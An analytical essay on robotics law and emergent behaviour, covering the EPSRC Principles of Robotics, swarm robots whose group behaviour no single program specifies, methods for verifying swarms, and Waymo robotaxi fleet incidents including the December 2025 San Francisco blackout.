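# Emergent behaviour in robots and the limits of a duty to comply with the law

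## The duty to comply, and what emergent behaviour means

Robots sense and act on the physical world in homes, hospitals and streets, where laws already govern what people may do. The duty to comply requires those who design, sell or operate a robot to ensure that it behaves within existing law. This duty is harder to meet for robots than for most products, because much of a robot's behaviour arises only when it interacts with its surroundings, other robots and people. Engineers call such behaviour emergent when no single rule or component of the robot accounts for it.

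An early statement of the duty came out of a retreat in Britain in September 2010, held by two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. People from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five "Principles of Robotics" there, and EPSRC put them online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) later reprinted them unchanged in a journal. Under the second principle, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and people should design and operate robots "as far as is practicable" to comply with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. One of the group's aims was to "proactively head off any potential unintended consequences" of bringing robots into society.

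### Two wordings and the reasons for them

The group wrote every principle twice, once in what it called a semi-legal version and once for a general audience. The general version of the second principle reads: "Robots should be designed and operated to comply with existing law, including privacy". The qualifier has gone, and this changes what counts as failure. Suppose a delivery robot drives into a forbidden area because wet leaves cover the marking on the ground, and suppose that no available sensor or other precaution could have prevented it. Under the semi-legal version its maker has done what the principle asks. Under the general version the maker has fallen short, since the robot did not comply. The first wording sets a standard for what people must do beforehand, the second for how the robot must turn out, and emergent behaviour is where the two come apart most often. (How much "practicable"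 demands is a separate matter, on which British safety law has a long history.)

The qualifier "as far as is practicable" probably applies to both designers and operators, though the journal text leaves some doubt. It reads "designed; operated as far as is practicable", which taken literally could soften the duty for operators but leave it absolute for designers. However, Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, and Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, both quote "designed & operated", and Bryson helped write the principles, so the semicolon is probably a mistake.

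Boden and colleagues argue in their commentary that designers need reminding to obey the law because they are not lawyers and could break it unintentionally, though hardly anybody sets out to build a lawbreaking robot. A robot that does its task as well as possible may still break a law meant to protect people. Their example is a care robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends medical data to a hospital. Recording more data helps the hospital but further compromises the person's rights to privacy and to refuse treatment. The designers therefore have to strike a balance early, for instance by limiting how long the data is kept or by fitting an off-switch.

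The rest of the commentary discusses who is responsible for a robot's actions. Designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may learn and adapt its behaviour. Users may make a robot do things its designers did not foresee, and an owner may have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. If the robot's actions break the law, legal and moral responsibility always falls on one or more human beings. By placing responsibility on humans, the principle corrects Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the second of which requires a robot to obey human orders. Bryson explains that even describing a robot as obeying implied that it was a moral agent, so the group instead said that robots are ordinary technology and must meet ordinary standards and laws.

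This commentary begins with the claim that we "can make sure" that designers build robots to obey human laws, but goes on to describe robots that learn and users who surprise the designer. Both are reasons to doubt that anyone can make sure, and the principle never resolves this tension. Bryson's own later gloss is more cautious, calling it a "non-trivial" task to bring such a novel technology into line with legal norms of privacy and safety.

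### What makes behaviour emergent

Even a very simple robot can show emergence. One example is a small wheeled robot with one sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest object ahead of it or to its right, and two rules: steer left if the distance is under 30 centimetres, and steer right if it is over. When placed beside a wall, the robot will travel all the way round the room. Neither rule is about walls, rooms or circuits, so the circuit results from the rules and the room together.

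Emergent behaviour in the same machine can come from three sources. The first is the robot's surroundings. If somebody leaves a door open, the robot follows the wall through the doorway and perhaps into the road, where traffic law applies to it, even though its program has not changed. The second is contact between robots. If two of these machines pass right side to right side on an open floor, each senses the other as the nearest object, and they can end up circling each other. A designer who tests a single robot will never see this. The third is learning. If the robot can adjust its 30-centimetre distance from the wall to finish its circuits sooner, it will increase that distance over the weeks, because a path further from the wall is shorter. It ends up driving through the middle of the room, where people walk. Nobody programmed that behaviour, and a test on the day of sale would not have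 revealed it.

Emergent behaviour can still be foreseeable. Anyone can work out on paper that the two steering rules lead round the room, and an engineer may well choose them for that purpose. For larger systems, engineers can use model checking, in which a program searches the states that a model of the system can reach for any that break a stated requirement. The programme of TAROS (2015), a British robotics conference, lists a talk by Antuña, Araiza-Illan, Eder and Campos on model checking for the emergent behaviours of swarm navigation algorithms. The search covers only what the model includes, so if the model leaves out an open door, the search will not show that the robot can go through it into the road.

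How specific the foresight has to be also matters. ProcessOnline's *Official standard for robot ethics released* reports that BS 8611, the 2016 British standard on robot ethics, which incorporated the EPSRC principles, lists self-learning systems exceeding their remit as a hazard. Since the standard appeared, a manufacturer can hardly claim that nobody imagined a learning robot going astray, but it may still have had no way to tell that this robot would drift into the middle of this room. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has built an account of robot law around this difficulty, that a particular failure is often hard to foresee even when the general kind of failure is easy to foresee.

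An unintended consequence, by contrast, is an effect that designers and operators did not aim at, whether or not they could have foreseen it and whether or not it breaks a law. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, gives a hypothetical case from a hospital ward. Elderly patients often become dehydrated, partly because they struggle to reach and handle their drinks, so the hospital brings in a robot to help them. The robot works perfectly and never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more, and staff may respond by fitting catheters, which can leave patients with incontinence that they rarely recover from. Those patients may then need specialist accommodation and occupy hospital beds until somebody finds it. Other patients fall on their way to the toilet.

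This robot does not obviously break any law. It does just what its designers specified, so its own behaviour is not emergent, and the harm comes from how the ward responds. Boddington adds that the problem is worst when the robot is particularly good at its job. So even if everyone fulfils a duty to comply with the law, some unintended consequences will remain. By contrast, the wall-following robot's circuit of the room is emergent, but it is also intended and lawful.

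### Precise rules, open-textured rules and strict offences

Existing law presents an engineer with different kinds of rules. Some are precise and name a quantity or an event, such as a speed limit or a red light. Others are open-textured, meaning that applying their key word, such as "reasonable" or "careful", takes judgment in each situation. Strict offences require no proof of fault. These categories can overlap (a speed limit is precise, and in Britain speeding is also a strict offence), but each is hard to build into a machine for a different reason.

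Precise rules can be simple to test, but they cause difficulty when a situation calls for an exception or when rules conflict. A blog post, *robot law* (2006), proposed replacing Asimov's laws with a framework of concrete, objective rules taken from real legal systems. Much of the framework would need no human-like intelligence, so a builder could test it with toy robot kits, photosensors and simple algorithms. A program can check whether a vehicle has crossed a solid line, but it will also report a violation when a fallen tree blocks the lane and any sensible driver would go round. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, point out that laws can contradict each other between councils, regions, countries and continents, which the principles do not explicitly consider. A robot that moves between places therefore needs several sets of rules and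 a way to determine which one applies.

With open-textured rules the trouble starts earlier, because there is nothing to measure. Boden and colleagues give an example in discussing whether an owner may fit a robot with a taser against thieves. They would forbid it, and they note that under existing law the question would generally be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault "without reasonable excuse". A court answers that question after the event, when it knows the facts, but a designer who wants the robot to comply must answer it in advance, for situations nobody has described yet, and turn the answer into thresholds. Those thresholds are precise, but they are the designer's guess at the law rather than the law itself. Standards bodies face a similar choice when they write for many industries at once, and Hazards Forum's *robots we can trust* describes the continuing problem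 of balancing broad principles against detailed prescription.

Strict offences may be clear and easy to check, but they allow no tolerance for error. A driver who exceeds the limit without noticing the sign has still committed the offence, and careful preparation does not help unless the statute offers a defence of due diligence. Engineering can achieve low failure rates, but not zero. If a robot breaks a strict rule with probability $p$ on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one offence in $n$ trips is $1-(1-p)^n$. Even at one breach per million trips, which would be a very good rate, the chance of at least one offence in a million trips is about 63 per cent. The qualifier in the second principle and the law differ most on strict offences, because a company could do everything practicable and still commit them.

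### Three objections to the principle

Müller considers it trivially true that robots must comply with existing laws. He argues that nobody can normally say they will obey the law only "as far as is practicable", so the phrase should be explained or removed. He also objects more broadly that the principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands, even though an action can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal. A reader who finds a legal obligation in a list of things one "should" do may think it optional, when ignoring it risks punishment. And because the list mostly restates existing law, it leaves out ethical demands that go further. Müller would move the second principle to first place and have it state what British and EU law requires and then, separately, what more the group wants.

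Boden and colleagues give a partial answer. They say that the principles are not "hard-and-fast laws", and a reminder to designers who are not lawyers has to repeat some law. Bryson goes further and treats the repetition as the message, since the group wanted to tell the public that responsibility for robots is no different from responsibility for other products. Neither text explains "practicable". Probably the best defence of the word, which neither gives, is that a duty to design a robot so that it will not speed is different from the law on speeding. The law binds whoever is answerable for the vehicle, without any qualifier. The design duty comes earlier and concerns precautions, and for a machine with emergent behaviour it can only require what people are able to do. The phrase makes sense on this reading, but Müller is right that the principle as written invites the other reading, in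 which the law itself has to be followed only as far as practicable.

Boddington objects to what the word "comply" leaves out. Judging whether a robot is safe requires knowing what task it performs, which is often hard to say within a larger system, even for the people who work there. A care assistant who brings a drink may also be reassuring the patient and noticing that something is wrong. If a robot replaces the assistant, these unrecorded tasks may go undone or fall to somebody else. Boddington would therefore require compliance with local norms and institutional rules as well as the law, and careful testing where the robot is used.

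The original text partly allows for this. It gives duties to users and owners, allows designer and user to share the fault, and urges roboticists to work with social scientists and lawyers to understand the consequences of their research. These are sound instructions, but they tell people to look for downstream harm without making anyone responsible for finding it. With the drinking robot, the manufacturer could study the device, the hospital could study the ward, and each could reasonably regard the catheters as the other's responsibility.

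A further objection is that the principles suit present robots better than future ones, partly because they lack a clear and flexible definition of a robot. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues quote the definition in the international vocabulary standard ISO 8373, under which a robot is an actuated mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. This definition is broad enough to cover vehicles, drones and factory arms, but it does not distinguish machines whose behaviour stays fixed from machines that learn, the distinction that matters most for a duty to comply.

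Bryson accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. She says the principles are policy for the immediate present, meant to stop people from blaming a robot for what its maker or operator did, and that policy works better when it is hard to change. This fairly answers anyone who wants rules for robots with feelings or legal personhood. It is a weaker answer for robots that learn, because the group's own commentary in 2010 already included learning among the things a designer has to consider. Gning and colleagues list the limits and boundaries of learning robots among the open research questions. They also doubt that one set of principles can serve every type of robot, and would write separate guidance for domestic, medical and military machines. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that a workshop held in Sheffield in April 2016 to review the principles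 concluded unanimously that they should be amended through "a thorough and inclusive process".

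## Robot swarms and behaviour that no single robot was programmed to produce

A robot swarm is a group of simple, often identical robots that work without a central controller, each reacting to what it senses nearby. Maris and te Boekhorst described a well-known example in *Exploiting physical constraints* (1996). They put small robots into a square arena scattered with cubes. The robots' program only made them steer away from obstacles and had no instructions for handling cubes, yet the robots gathered the cubes into heaps.

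### How avoiding obstacles builds a heap

Each robot detected obstacles with infrared sensors, and the placement of those sensors explains the behaviour. *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots* (Song, Kim and Shell, 2012) lists six sensors per robot and other descriptions mention two, but the mechanism needs only one on each side of the front, with a gap between them wide enough for a cube. If a robot meets a cube off-centre, one of the sensors detects it and the robot turns away. If it meets the cube head-on, neither sensor detects it, so the robot drives on and pushes the cube.

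The robot keeps pushing the cube until something else, such as a second cube, comes within reach of a side sensor, and then it turns away. It has no gripper, so it leaves the first cube close to the second. Two cubes side by side are wider than the gap between the side sensors, so robots tend to detect the pair and avoid it, while they go on pushing single cubes towards it.

A robot can still hit the edge of a heap head-on and push a cube out again, so heaps also lose cubes. Song and colleagues use a condition from earlier theoretical work to tell which effect wins. For heaps of $n$ objects, let

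$$g(n)=\frac{\text{objects removed from heaps of size } n}{\text{objects added to heaps of size } n}.$$

If $g(n)$ falls steadily as $n$ grows, larger heaps lose relatively less and the objects end up in one heap, given enough time.

With one more sensor in the middle of its front, the robot would detect the cube ahead and avoid it, as its designer presumably wanted, and the cubes would mostly stay where they were. Wider cubes would have the same effect.

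The arena's walls also set off the side sensors, so robots drop cubes there, and Maris and te Boekhorst counted those cubes as lost. Song and colleagues studied this wall effect with five robots and 20 square boxes in an octagonal arena 4.5 metres across. Their robots drove straight ahead and turned at random when the bumper was pressed in, which took the weight of at least two boxes. In all three 90-minute trials, most heaps formed against the walls. The researchers then added one infrared sensor on the right side and two new movements. Robots called twisters knocked boxes loose from the wall and headed for the middle, while diggers stayed near the wall and opened gaps behind the boxes. Two twisters and three diggers built a single large heap in the middle in all three trials. One twister and four diggers finished one trial in 25 minutes, the fastest time, but failed in another. With five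 diggers, $g(n)$ did not fall steadily, because hardly any boxes reached the middle.

### A rule about the group, a program for one robot

Suppose a warehouse uses robots like these and a fire regulation requires its exit to stay clear. The regulation covers where the boxes end up, but the engineer programs only how one robot steers. With the simpler program, most heaps form at the walls, so one could block the exit. Nobody could find this breach by reading the program, because it doesn't mention any locations.

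Engineers would like to derive a program from the rule it must satisfy, but nobody knows how to do this in general. They usually write a program, work out or observe what the group does, and revise the program. Observation can miss rare outcomes, so computer scientists have tried to prove what a swarm will do.

Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, took a swarm that stays together by radio alone. Each robot broadcasts an "I am here" message over a limited range and counts the neighbours whose messages it receives. If the count drops below a threshold $\alpha$, the robot turns round by 180 degrees. Once the count recovers, it turns at random, so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself. The group wrote these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: $\Box$ means "at every moment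 from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "at some moment from now on". Joining the formulas for all the robots gave a description of the swarm, and the same notation expressed what the swarm ought to do:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\forall i\;\mathrm{neighbours}(i)\ge 1 \qquad\qquad \Diamond\Box\,\forall i\;\mathrm{neighbours}(i)\ge k$$

The left formula requires that, again and again, there is a moment when every robot has at least one other in range. The right formula requires that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least $k$ others in range.

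Winfield and colleagues kept the logic manageable by putting the robots on a grid with four headings, letting only one move at a time, leaving out collision avoidance and setting $\alpha$ to 1. They had still only begun on proofs. An initial study suggested that an automated theorem prover could handle a finite grid and a finite number of robots, but it took a long time. They point out that a swarm could satisfy the formula on the right and still break up into separate groups of $k+1$ robots, which can happen with this algorithm. A proof of the formula would therefore not have shown that the swarm stays together. An engineer who translates a legal rule into logic likewise risks proving something other than compliance with the rule.

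Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) used model checking in *Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. Model checking searches every state the model can reach, so its results also cover runs that tests would miss. However, they checked swarms of only two or three robots, as Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. A rough count based on the 2005 model shows why they checked so few. On a five-by-five grid, a robot with four headings and two modes of movement can be in any of 200 states. Three such robots have 8 million possible combinations of states, and ten have about $10^{23}$.

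Checking a fixed number of robots also leaves open what happens when somebody adds one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins. They call a property $\varphi$ emergent for a swarm design $S$ if there is a threshold $t$ such that

$$S(n)\models\varphi \quad\text{for every } n\ge t,$$

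which means that every swarm of at least $t$ robots has the property. Their procedure follows a few named robots exactly and, for all the others, records which states at least one robot occupies but not how many do. It cuts off cycles that repeat too often to matter to the property, and then counts how many robots it takes to produce every remaining pattern of behaviour. From that number upwards, adding robots changes nothing that $\varphi$ can express. Either all larger swarms have the property or none do, so a single model check at that size settles the question.

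Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on a related algorithm that should gather robots into a cluster. They checked whether every robot "knows" it will eventually be connected to all the others for good. In this technical sense, a robot knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the robot's own internal state. On a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join up, the threshold was 16 robots, and the property fails at that size. It therefore fails for every larger swarm too, and they conclude that the robots will not settle into a stable cluster.

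This result is the most general of the three because it covers an unlimited number of robots, but it holds for one small grid and one parameter setting. In that setting, Kouvaros and Lomuscio set a threshold to zero, and the algorithm turns a robot round when the number of neighbours still in contact with a lost robot is "less than" that threshold. Read literally, the rule can never apply, because no count is below zero. We may therefore learn little from the negative result about the algorithm as its designer meant it.

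### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for assembling many kinds of evidence, of which proof is only one. It addresses a gap in the ISO standards for service and industrial robots, which cover the safety of a single robot but not the behaviour of a swarm as a whole. The process adapts University of York guidance on the safety of machine learning. The paper's example is a swarm that takes in, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

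The process has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one if they find a problem. They begin by describing the room, the robots and the hazards, such as collisions and blocked escape routes. They trace how one robot's failure spreads through its neighbours to the group. For example, a robot with a faulty wheel may stop in an aisle and others bunch up behind it. The engineers then set the safety requirements and decide what the tests must cover, including slopes, dry floors and radio faults. After that, they choose the robots' control program and verify it against the requirements. Finally, they install it on real robots, test again and log the differences they expect between test and everyday use. Each stage contributes part of a safety case, a structured argument that the swarm is acceptably safe for this use.

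The requirements give numbers for the group. The selection below also shows what information somebody would need in order to check each one.

| Requirement | Limit | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed near a guest | under 0.25 m/s within 3 m | one robot's speed and distance |
| Speed near a trained worker | under 0.5 m/s within 2 m | one robot's speed and distance |
| Standing still outside the delivery area | no longer than 100 seconds | one robot's movements |
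| Share of robots standing still there | fewer than 10% at any time | the state of every robot |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person | 10 per 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm, or 20 with faults | a running total |
| High-impact collisions | one in a day without faults, two in a day with faults | a running total |

An engineer can write the speed limits into each robot's program, provided that the robot can detect people and that people carry devices that signal their position. The limits in the last three rows can't be programmed this way, because the robots exchange data only with others nearby and none can tell whether its approach to a guest is the swarm's tenth or eleventh. Somebody therefore has to show in advance that the program keeps the total low enough. The limits are the designers' estimates of what is safe and realistic for these robots, and no law specifies them.

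In 2023, most of the evidence was still only planned. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team tried out nearly all of them in a simulation of its four-by-four-metre laboratory. For the later stages, *AERoS* proposes methods such as simulation for wheel faults and probabilistic model checking for the share of stationary robots. It acknowledges that a worked example of the whole process is still missing, excludes robots that learn, and leaves regulatory requirements to future work.

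### Testing the fire exit

Abeywickrama and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, then tested a small version of the cloakroom. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, wandered at random through a room of 3.7 by 3.7 metres, looking for three carriers to bring to one wall. The safety rules were that no robot should ever enter a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the fire exit, and that no more than one should be in the amber strip around it. The team tested whether the robots met these rules in a simple simulation, a detailed physics simulation and a mathematical model fed with data from both, and finally on real robots.

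The swarm broke the rule in the model, in the detailed simulation and in the trials with real robots. In the model, which was built from 1,000 runs of the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 moments. The average was 46 seconds out of 200 over ten runs of the detailed simulation, and 73 seconds out of 200 over five trials with real robots. The simulations understated the fault, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five real trials, the robots moved randomly and the tracking had gaps.

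The swarm's behaviour in the red zone seems predictable from the controllers alone, although the team presents the requirements as being about emergent behaviour that nobody could predict that way. The swarm broke the red-zone rule because nobody had yet put it into the robots' program, which contains nothing about an exit. The zone takes up about 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots were spread over the room at random, at least one would be in the zone with probability $1-0.885^5$, or about 46 per cent, which is 91 seconds out of 200. The real robots stayed somewhat below that, perhaps because they all started on the opposite side of the room.

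Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming each robot to keep away from it. This works in theory, because the zone stays empty if each robot stays out. The limit on stationary robots has no equally simple fix. With five robots, "fewer than 10 per cent" means that not even one may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. In the simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding each other than searching or carrying, and they could end up dodging one another indefinitely. The team proposes spreading the robots out better and adding random time limits to the avoidance manoeuvres, but had not tested either change when the peer-reviewed version appeared in May 2025.

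### Results from 2025 and 2026

Other recent work also shows the gap between simulation and reality. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) presents an automatic search for the behaviours a given type of robot can produce in a group, such as gathering, dispersing or chasing each other in a circle. Behaviours found in simulation were much less likely to work on real robots if the simulation had not been calibrated against real sensors and motors. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) describes a swarm whose designers worked out its interactions beforehand in a formal language for communicating processes. They ran the swarm in simulation and on physical robots, and found and corrected one possible fault.

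Another approach is to check the swarm while it operates. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a swarm of eight drones, each with a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the drone's behaviour against a stated rule as it flies. Every half second, the monitor calculates a box containing all the positions the drone could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it. If a neighbour's box overlaps with the drone's own, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. To test this outdoors, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. No drones collided in the campaign's 140 vehicle flights, which included six flights by the full swarm.

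This removes the need to predict the swarm's behaviour, at least for collisions, which always involve a pair of drones that can compare boxes. The radio is the weak point. Messages usually took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to arrive, but the slowest took almost 2.8 seconds, which leaves little more than a second of the four-second forecast. The monitor has enough computing power to handle 3,968 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail with far fewer. They also surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent included one with more than three drones.

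An operator responsible for a swarm can therefore make useful but narrow claims. If the beacon works, the cloakroom's operator could tell a fire officer that five robots of this model, with this program and three carriers, keep clear of the exit in this room. The claim would not apply to an event with 10,000 guests, or even to the same room with a rail of coats in front of the beacon. If the number of robots, the layout or the software changes, the operator has to test again before relying on the claim.

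## Trouble caused by many robotaxis following the same rule

Robotaxi companies run hundreds of cars in one city, all with the same software. The cars' behaviour is therefore correlated, even though nobody programs them to act as a swarm. If one car handles a situation badly, any other car that meets the same situation will probably make the same mistake. Human drivers also make plenty of mistakes, but theirs tend to differ. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had trouble of this kind in San Francisco in 2021, 2024 and 2025, each time with a rule that seemed sensible for a single car.

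### The dead-end street

In 2021 Waymo's cars kept driving into a dead-end block of 15th Avenue, turning round and driving out again. One resident estimated that up to 50 came on some days, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. A neighbour also described fleets of cars coming through for at least six to eight weeks.

Waymo said the cars were obeying a city scheme, Slow Streets (CBS News calls it "Safe Streets"), which limited traffic on about 30 residential corridors, including a street nearby. Most likely, the route-planning software ruled out the restricted street, and the best remaining route from some directions led into the dead end and back. Waymo's cars kept choosing the same detour because they shared a map and a planning program. Fifty human drivers would probably have found several different detours, and anyone who ended up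 in the dead end once would have avoided it the next time.

Nobody seems to have broken any law. Waymo said its software "was obeying the same road rules that any car is required to follow", and the nuisance came from the cars following those rules. Every car had a human safety driver ready to step in if it did something dangerous, but each driver saw only a lawful turn in a quiet street, and only the residents saw all the turns. Waymo announced no specific fix and said that it continually adjusts to the city's changing road rules.

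### Horns in a car park

In 2024 Waymo started keeping cars in a car park beside a block of flats in the South of Market district. A resident complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that the cars had honked at each other at all hours for two weeks. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk to avoid collisions on public roads, where another driver can hear the warning and brake. In the car park, the cars had to manoeuvre close to each other, so they kept setting off one another's horns, although the other car had no driver to warn.

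The number of possible encounters grows much faster than the number of cars. Two cars make one pair, but 50 cars make $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ pairs. Cars can't honk at each other in a test with only one car, and they have far fewer chances to do so in a test with two than in a full car park, even though most pairs there won't meet on a given night.

Waymo said it had found the cause of the honking and was working on a fix. After the company sent out the patch, a livestream by Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby, showed the cars still honking at 4 a.m. on a Saturday. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Waymo's director of product and operations then appeared on her stream to say that all the cars had a new update and the problem was over.

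It is less clear whether the honking was unlawful than it was for the dead-end street. California's vehicle code allows drivers to use the horn only when reasonably necessary for safe driving. That standard is open to interpretation, and it is doubtful that the rule applies in a private car park. If there was a breach, it was Waymo's, since nobody was in the cars. Neither newspaper account mentions a fine.

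### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn, as California law requires of human drivers. But sometimes a car also sent a request to remote staff, who respond without taking control of the car, and waited until someone confirmed that it could go.

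Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent requests for checks faster than staff could answer them.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo did not disclose how many cars had stalled at a California Public Utilities Commission hearing on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission figures in a written filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended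 with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Some later accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 cars were in the area.

The first signals failed around noon, and Waymo reports no notable difficulty for the next few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and cars began waiting at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

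### How the backlog builds up

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a system can cope for hours and then fail. Suppose 800 cars each meet 12 dark signals an hour and request confirmation at 5 per cent of them. Ten members of staff answer 40 requests an hour each. Then

$$800 \times 12 \times 0.05 = 480 \text{ requests an hour}, \qquad 10 \times 40 = 400 \text{ answers an hour},$$

and the backlog grows by 80 an hour. A car that joins the queue behind 80 others waits 12 minutes, probably at a junction. The growth slows down after a while, because waiting cars do not meet any new signals. If nothing else changed, the queue would level off at about 133 cars, each waiting about 20 minutes.

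The same assumptions give very different results for smaller fleets:

| Cars | Requests an hour | Share of staff capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15% | staff answer at once |
| 200 | 120 | 30% | hardly any waiting |
| 600 | 360 | 90% | some waiting at busy moments, but staff keep up |
| 800 | 480 | 120% | the backlog grows |

The limit is about 667 cars. A company that had grown from 200 cars to 600 would have had no serious trouble in any earlier blackout, so it might reasonably have concluded that its procedure worked.

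Testing one car cannot reveal the problem, however long the test lasts. Each time, the car stops at the dark signal, sends its request, receives an answer within a minute and a half and drives on, exactly as designed. The problem is the ratio of cars to staff, so a test can reveal it only by including both. The calculation above can reveal it without a test of 800 cars, provided that somebody thinks of a citywide power cut and has a realistic figure for how often the cars will request help.

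Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many staff were on duty. In March 2026 it told city supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is roughly one operator for every 43 cars, which is comfortable when the cars need help at different times but not when a blackout means they all need it at once.

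### What the stalled cars did to the city

The fullest official account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency, fire and police departments. It identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way. Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a working fire.

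Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. So the overload had spread from the staff who respond to requests from the cars to the staff who take calls from the fire brigade. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move by hand, while the city has records of at least four such incidents.

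SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. The backlog of requests probably explains most of the trouble in the evening, but it doesn't explain the Waymo that firefighters found obstructing traffic when they reached the burning substation at about 2.20 p.m., well over two hours before the surge in requests.

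The cars complied with the law when they stopped at the dark signals and took their turn. But California also generally forbids drivers to stop inside a junction and requires them to clear the way for an ambulance, and some of the stalled cars stayed in junctions and did not clear the way. Because the cars had no drivers, only Waymo could be held responsible. SFMTA lists the obstructions without accusing the company of a particular offence. The long waits on the hotline broke no specific deadline at the time, because the state requirement that operators let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds did not apply until 1 July 2026.

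### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo argues that the power cut was the main cause of the gridlock. The city had advised residents to stay at home, police had to direct traffic, and the cars crossed the great majority of dark signals without trouble. In its filing, the company calls the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge" and denies that the event raises any safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. At a city supervisors' hearing on 2 March, its representatives apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures.

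Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. City records support his point about timing. Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because ending the service does not remove cars that are already stuck. A suspension therefore has to come before the overload, and Waymo had about five hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge.

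Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote about the incident in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He suggests that handling the queue poorly can cause even longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car B is stuck behind car A and staff answer B first, B still cannot move. In the invented example, if a fifth of answers went to blocked cars, the ten staff would release only 320 cars an hour instead of 400, and the backlog would grow twice as fast. Staff can avoid this only if their system shows which car has to move first, and Smith doubts this is easy when a company treats each car as independent.

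He was partly speculating, and Waymo has since confirmed the backlog but not its cause within the queueing system. He also describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable, and the evidence supports him on this. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times, and according to SFMTA the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Waymo may not have faced a power cut of this size before, but it already depended on a limited number of staff.

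Waymo has made several changes to reduce the backlog. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so that they ask less often. If this halved the share of signals at which cars ask in the example above, 800 cars would make 240 requests an hour and ten staff could easily cope. But cars will also cross more dark junctions without the human check that Waymo once thought necessary. The company also told supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by urgency. According to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how large a surge the system could now handle.

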